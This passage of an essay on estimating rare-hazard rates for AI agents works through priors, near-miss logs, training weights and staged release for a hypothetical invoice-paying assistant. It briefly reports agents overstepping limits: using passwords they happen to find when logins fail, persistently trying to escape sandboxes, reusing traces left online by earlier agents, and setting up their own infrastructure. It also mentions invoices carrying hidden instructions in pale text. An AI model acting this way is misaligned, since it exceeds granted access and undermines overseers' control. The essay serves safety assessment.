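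Few people can justify an entire probability distribution for a hazard's rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a method that needs only a limited statement from the assessor, such as being 50% sure that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. If the claim being tested is that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, that prior puts the other 50% just above 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 tasks in which the hazard does not occur, confidence in the claim rises from 50% to about 95%. An assessor who started out only 10% sure would reach about 68%.

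For driverless cars, the same approach cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million, but only for someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. That much confidence would be hard to justify before the cars had driven.

The previous version's record can also inform the prior, but with diminishing returns. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of a vehicle that had completed 200 scenarios in a new setting without failing. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised conservative confidence in its safety from 84% to about 90%, where it levelled off. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the second version of a car still needed a lot of new driving, even though the first had covered 69 million miles without a death and the assessors were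 80% confident that the second was safer. The accounting assistant's old logs contain no payments, so the prior for payments has to come from somewhere else.

### Human analogues

Accounts clerks already handle forged invoices, so their record is an obvious place to start. Suppose hypothetically that clerks pay one forgery for every 5,000 invoices they process. If the assistant paid forgeries at the same rate, a run of 200 invoices would include at least one paid forgery about 4% of the time. A developer who treated the whole run as one task but kept the rate of 1 in 5,000 would underestimate the risk per run by a factor of nearly 200.

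The clerks' figure is probably too low, because it includes only the forgeries that somebody discovered. It also reflects forgeries written to fool people. An invoice with instructions hidden in pale text would not fool a clerk who can't see them, so the clerks' records contain no information about that attack.

Human clerks also make more varied mistakes than copies of the same agent do. Suppose a fraudster sends the same forged invoice to 1,000 companies, and each clerk has a 10% chance of paying it. About 100 companies will lose money. If all 1,000 companies instead use the same agent, and one forgery in ten fools it, a given forgery might succeed at almost every company or almost none. The average loss is the same, but a single forgery could now cause losses at almost all 1,000 companies. A prior based on clerks can therefore have the right average and still badly understate the worst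 case.

Records of insider incidents (theft or sabotage by staff) show what someone with legitimate access can do, but they are less useful for setting frequencies. An employee who steals usually has a motive and has to weigh the chance of being caught, whereas the overeager agents in Anthropic's log were trying to finish their users' work. Insider theft might happen once in thousands of working years, while an agent could use a password it happens to find whenever a login fails. Obstacles to the task may therefore be a better predictor of agent incidents than opportunities for gain.

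### Expert judgement

Experts can consider hazards that have no record, but they may be poor at using their knowledge to estimate how often such hazards will occur. Bishop and colleagues call intuitive judgement notoriously unreliable for deciding how much confidence a period of safe operation should give.

With a gamma prior, a developer can ask a fraud investigator for her best estimate, then ask an easier question: how many clean tasks would it take for her to halve it? Her answer is b, because n clean tasks lower the average estimate from a/b to a/(b + n), which is half as large when n equals b. If she says 1 in 1,000 and would halve it after 1,000 clean tasks, her prior carries the same weight as observing one event in 1,000 tasks. If she would want 10,000 clean tasks, it carries the same weight as observing ten events in 10,000.

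When experts disagree, the way a developer combines their estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale) is about 1 in 3,200. The ordinary average is safer for deciding how much harm to prepare for, because it gives more weight to the higher estimate. The experts may also all make the same mistake. For example, specialists whose experience comes from chatbots and human clerks could all underestimate how persistently an agent would try to escape a sandbox.

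### Incident and near-miss reports

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a pilot can measure them sooner. Suppose that during 3,000 tasks the assistant proposes 30 payments to accounts that turn out to belong to fraudsters, and a clerk stops them all. The developer can then write

harm rate = P(near miss) × P(harm | near miss)

The near-miss rate is 1%, give or take about a third. The chance that a near miss turns into harm is harder to estimate, because it depends on who checks payments after launch. If nobody checks, the harm rate will be close to 1% even though the pilot recorded no harm.

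The log has to record whether each intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. Someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't, for example by replaying the recorded data in a simulation. They also find that logs that record failures without distinguishing types, such as missed hazards and false alarms, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log that records only "payment stopped" also omits the type of failure.

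Reports from other organisations help with hazards that are too rare to appear in one pilot. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes voluntary practices that three US agencies published on October 16, 2026. The agencies define a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight and that no operator or attacker directed. The article proposes a common record for such incidents, covering the assignment, the tools, what the agent did beyond its task, the evidence, how people detected and contained the incident, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for resuming work.

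This record would be valuable for deciding which hazards to test, but frequencies can't be calculated from it because it lacks the number of tasks that went well. Ten reports could come from a thousand tasks or a billion. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against calculating frequencies from these reports and recommends the rule of three instead, although the rule can make a side effect never observed in trials look more common than it is.

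Companies also have reasons not to report. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry had missed two decades of chances to record how well its methods worked, and they called for ways to counter market incentives for secrecy. Aviation regulators have required reports of severe incidents for decades, and the accident rate has fallen over that time, though reporting is unlikely to be the only reason. A similar scheme for agents would be much more useful for setting priors if each company also reported how many tasks its agents had run, and with what tools and permissions.

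### Training when the frequency is uncertain

To train the agent on forged invoices, a developer needs far more of them than real traffic supplies. Suppose they make up 10% of the training mix. The developer then gives each one an importance weight so that the agent doesn't learn to expect forgeries that often. If forgeries make up 1 in 1,000 deployed tasks, the correct weight is 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. A developer who estimates the frequency at 1 in 100,000 will use a weight of 0.0001, which is a hundred times too small. In a mix of 100,000 examples, the 10,000 forgeries will together count as much as one deployed task instead of 100.

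An invented example shows how this could change what the agent learns. A question to the clerk costs 1 and a paid forgery costs 100. Changed bank details appear on 95% of forged invoices and 2% of genuine ones. Assume training leads the agent to the habit in the table with the lowest weighted cost. The figures are per million invoices.

| Habit | Questions | Forgeries paid if 1 in 1,000 is forged | Forgeries paid if 1 in 100,000 is forged |
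|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ask when bank details have changed | About 20,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ask about everything | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer sets the rate at 1 in 100,000, paying everything looks cheapest, at 1,000 compared with about 20,000 for asking about changed details. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, paying everything costs 100,000, almost four times as much as asking.

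A minimum weight would prevent this. The developer could assume a frequency no lower than the pilot's upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and the agent would learn to ask about changed details. But if only 1 in 100,000 tasks involves a forgery, the clerk will answer about 2,100 questions for each forgery she stops, and she may stop reading them before one arrives. Two hundred hazards with a minimum of 1 in 1,000 each would also take up 20% of the training weight, even if together they arise in 0.2% of tasks. Tying the minimum to 3/n lets it fall as evidence accumulates. In this example, the questions would stop being worth asking after about 14,000 tasks without a forgery.

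Severity weighting multiplies each weight by the damage a mistake would do. The example already does this by counting a paid forgery 100 times as much as a question. If they counted equally, the agent would learn to pay everything at either frequency. But severity weighting doesn't correct a wrong frequency, because the error carries through to the product. It helps most when the damage is very large. If a paid forgery counted 10,000 times as much as a question, the agent would learn to ask about changed details even with the mistaken frequency. However, the developer has to assign a severity to each harm, and exaggerating it also produces needless questions.

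Some evidence suggests that considering severity can help an agent target its checks better. *CASEL* (2026) ranks an agent's proposed actions by the probability of an error multiplied by its consequences. In a controlled evaluation, this roughly halved its measure of losses from unchecked actions, compared with ranking by uncertainty alone. In another test, the user's intention was missing from 10% of actions. The system asked questions about 9.8% of all actions, 94% of the questions were warranted, and the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 19.1% to 8.4%. Such precise targeting would spare the clerk most needless questions, although real invoices may be harder to sort than the test cases.

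Worst-group optimisation does not use frequencies. It divides the training examples into groups and minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest. If the agent asks only about changed bank details, its average loss on forged invoices is 5.95, because 5% slip through at a loss of 100 each and asking about the other 95% adds a loss of 1 each. If it asks about every invoice, the average is 1 for both forged and genuine ones. The method would therefore teach the agent to ask about every invoice, even if only one in a billion were forged, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

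Combining a minimum weight with severity seems the most sensible of these methods when a hazard's frequency is uncertain. It limits the damage from an optimistic guess and requires fewer questions as the developer learns more.

### Staged release

A developer can also keep early use close to what the pilot covered by releasing the agent in stages. At first, a few customers might let it make payments of up to $100 to suppliers already on file, in runs of no more than an hour. The developer then raises the cap, adds customers or lengthens the runs as evidence comes in.

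Caps work even when the evidence is thin. If the hazard rate could be 1 in 1,000 and the agent pays every forgery, 10,000 payments of up to $10,000 could lose $100,000. With a $100 cap, the figure is $1,000. To get the same reduction by proving that the hazard was rarer, the developer would need 300,000 clean tasks. (The cap has to apply to the total per supplier, or the agent could pay a large forgery in instalments.)

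With shorter runs, the same test results can also justify allowing more attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, with four steps that must be completed in order. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests of each step, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The results justify allowing up to 169 attempts at individual steps if any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

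Wiping an agent's workspace between runs, and removing anything it left elsewhere, would bring a deployment closer to the favourable case. In AISI's tests, later agents reused what earlier ones had left on the internet, which is closer to the unfavourable case. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in real use than in testing, and the tests don't check this.

Bishop and colleagues formalise staged release with a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident stays within a chosen limit. A rough version uses the gamma prior worth one event in 1,000 tasks. After 3,000 tasks without an accident, the chance that the next m tasks are also clean is 4,000 / (4,000 + m), so a developer who wants a 90% chance of a clean next stage can allow 444 tasks. If those are clean, the following stage can be 11% larger. As the number of customers grows,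 they use up each allowance in less time.

A developer who followed this rule would need more than 50 stages to reach a million further tasks, and would have about a 0.4% chance of getting there without meeting the hazard. Staging can't realistically guarantee that nothing will go wrong, but it can keep the first few failures small enough to learn from. OpenAI, for example, found its long-running model's failures during limited internal use, in time for a pause.

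In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose deploying a car when its expected safety is acceptable, even though the true risk might be higher, as long as feedback from use can quickly reduce the uncertainty. One objection is that other road users bear some of this risk without having agreed to an experiment, and so do suppliers when an agent misdirects their payments. Littlewood and Strigini thought looser requirements early in a system's life could be legitimate if people treated them as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence.

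A developer can also limit individual actions. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, lets the agent act alone only when an action's risk score is below a threshold. It sets the threshold using n past actions with known outcomes, so that

(harmful actions below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

Even if no past actions were harmful, guaranteeing a limit of 1% takes 99 past actions, and guaranteeing a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 99,999. The guarantee holds only on average, and it requires future actions to resemble the past ones.

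That requirement makes it risky to loosen several limits at once. If the developer raises the payment cap, lengthens the runs and admits new suppliers in the same week, the evidence from the previous stage may no longer apply, and the developer will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. Requests that the current limits block can help the developer estimate what the agent will do under looser ones. If 4% of attempted payments exceed the $100 cap, the developer has a sample of what the agent will pay for once the cap goes up, without having made those payments.

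### Where staged release can mislead

Customers who volunteer for a pilot may be unusually careful. Suppose careful customers leave a powerful password within the agent's reach in 1 task in 10,000, and other customers do so in 1 in 200. A 3,000-task pilot with careful customers has a 74% chance of finding no such passwords, and finding none would put the upper bound at 1 in 1,000. If half the tasks after launch come from other customers, the true rate will be about 1 in 390. The developer could reduce this bias by choosing pilot customers at random from everyone who wants the product, and by recording the permissions each customer grants so that it can reweight the results. Even a representative pilot will become less accurate over time, because users tend to grant wider permissions as they gain experience.

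Some hazards also take time to show. Suppose companies need an average of 60 days to notice a corrupted ledger entry, with the chance of discovery constant from day to day. By the end of a 30-day pilot, companies would have noticed only about 21% of the corrupted entries. The 3,000 clean tasks then provide about as much evidence as 640 tasks with immediate discovery, and the bound is about 1 in 210 instead of 1 in 1,000. Waiting another 90 days before widening access would lower the bound to about 1 in 820. An audit of every entry at the end of the pilot would be faster, but neither the wait nor the audit would reveal a problem that appears only at the year-end close.

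Commercial pressure makes it tempting not to wait. Bishop and colleagues describe intense pressure to authorise driverless cars because of the money and political interest behind them. Testing also yields smaller gains as a product improves. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost 12-fold while the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold, because the testers had already found the faults that caused frequent failures.

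A developer under pressure can also repeat a pilot until one comes out clean, with no harms. Suppose the assistant's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and after each harm the developer patches the agent and starts a new 3,000-task pilot. Even if the patches achieve nothing, each pilot has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean pilot in 14 attempts is better than even. The developer may believe that the last patch worked. But a patch can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from the fix.

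To guard against this, the developer could decide before the first customer starts how large each stage will be and how many harms would halt it. It could also publish the results of every pilot, including those that ended in a patch.
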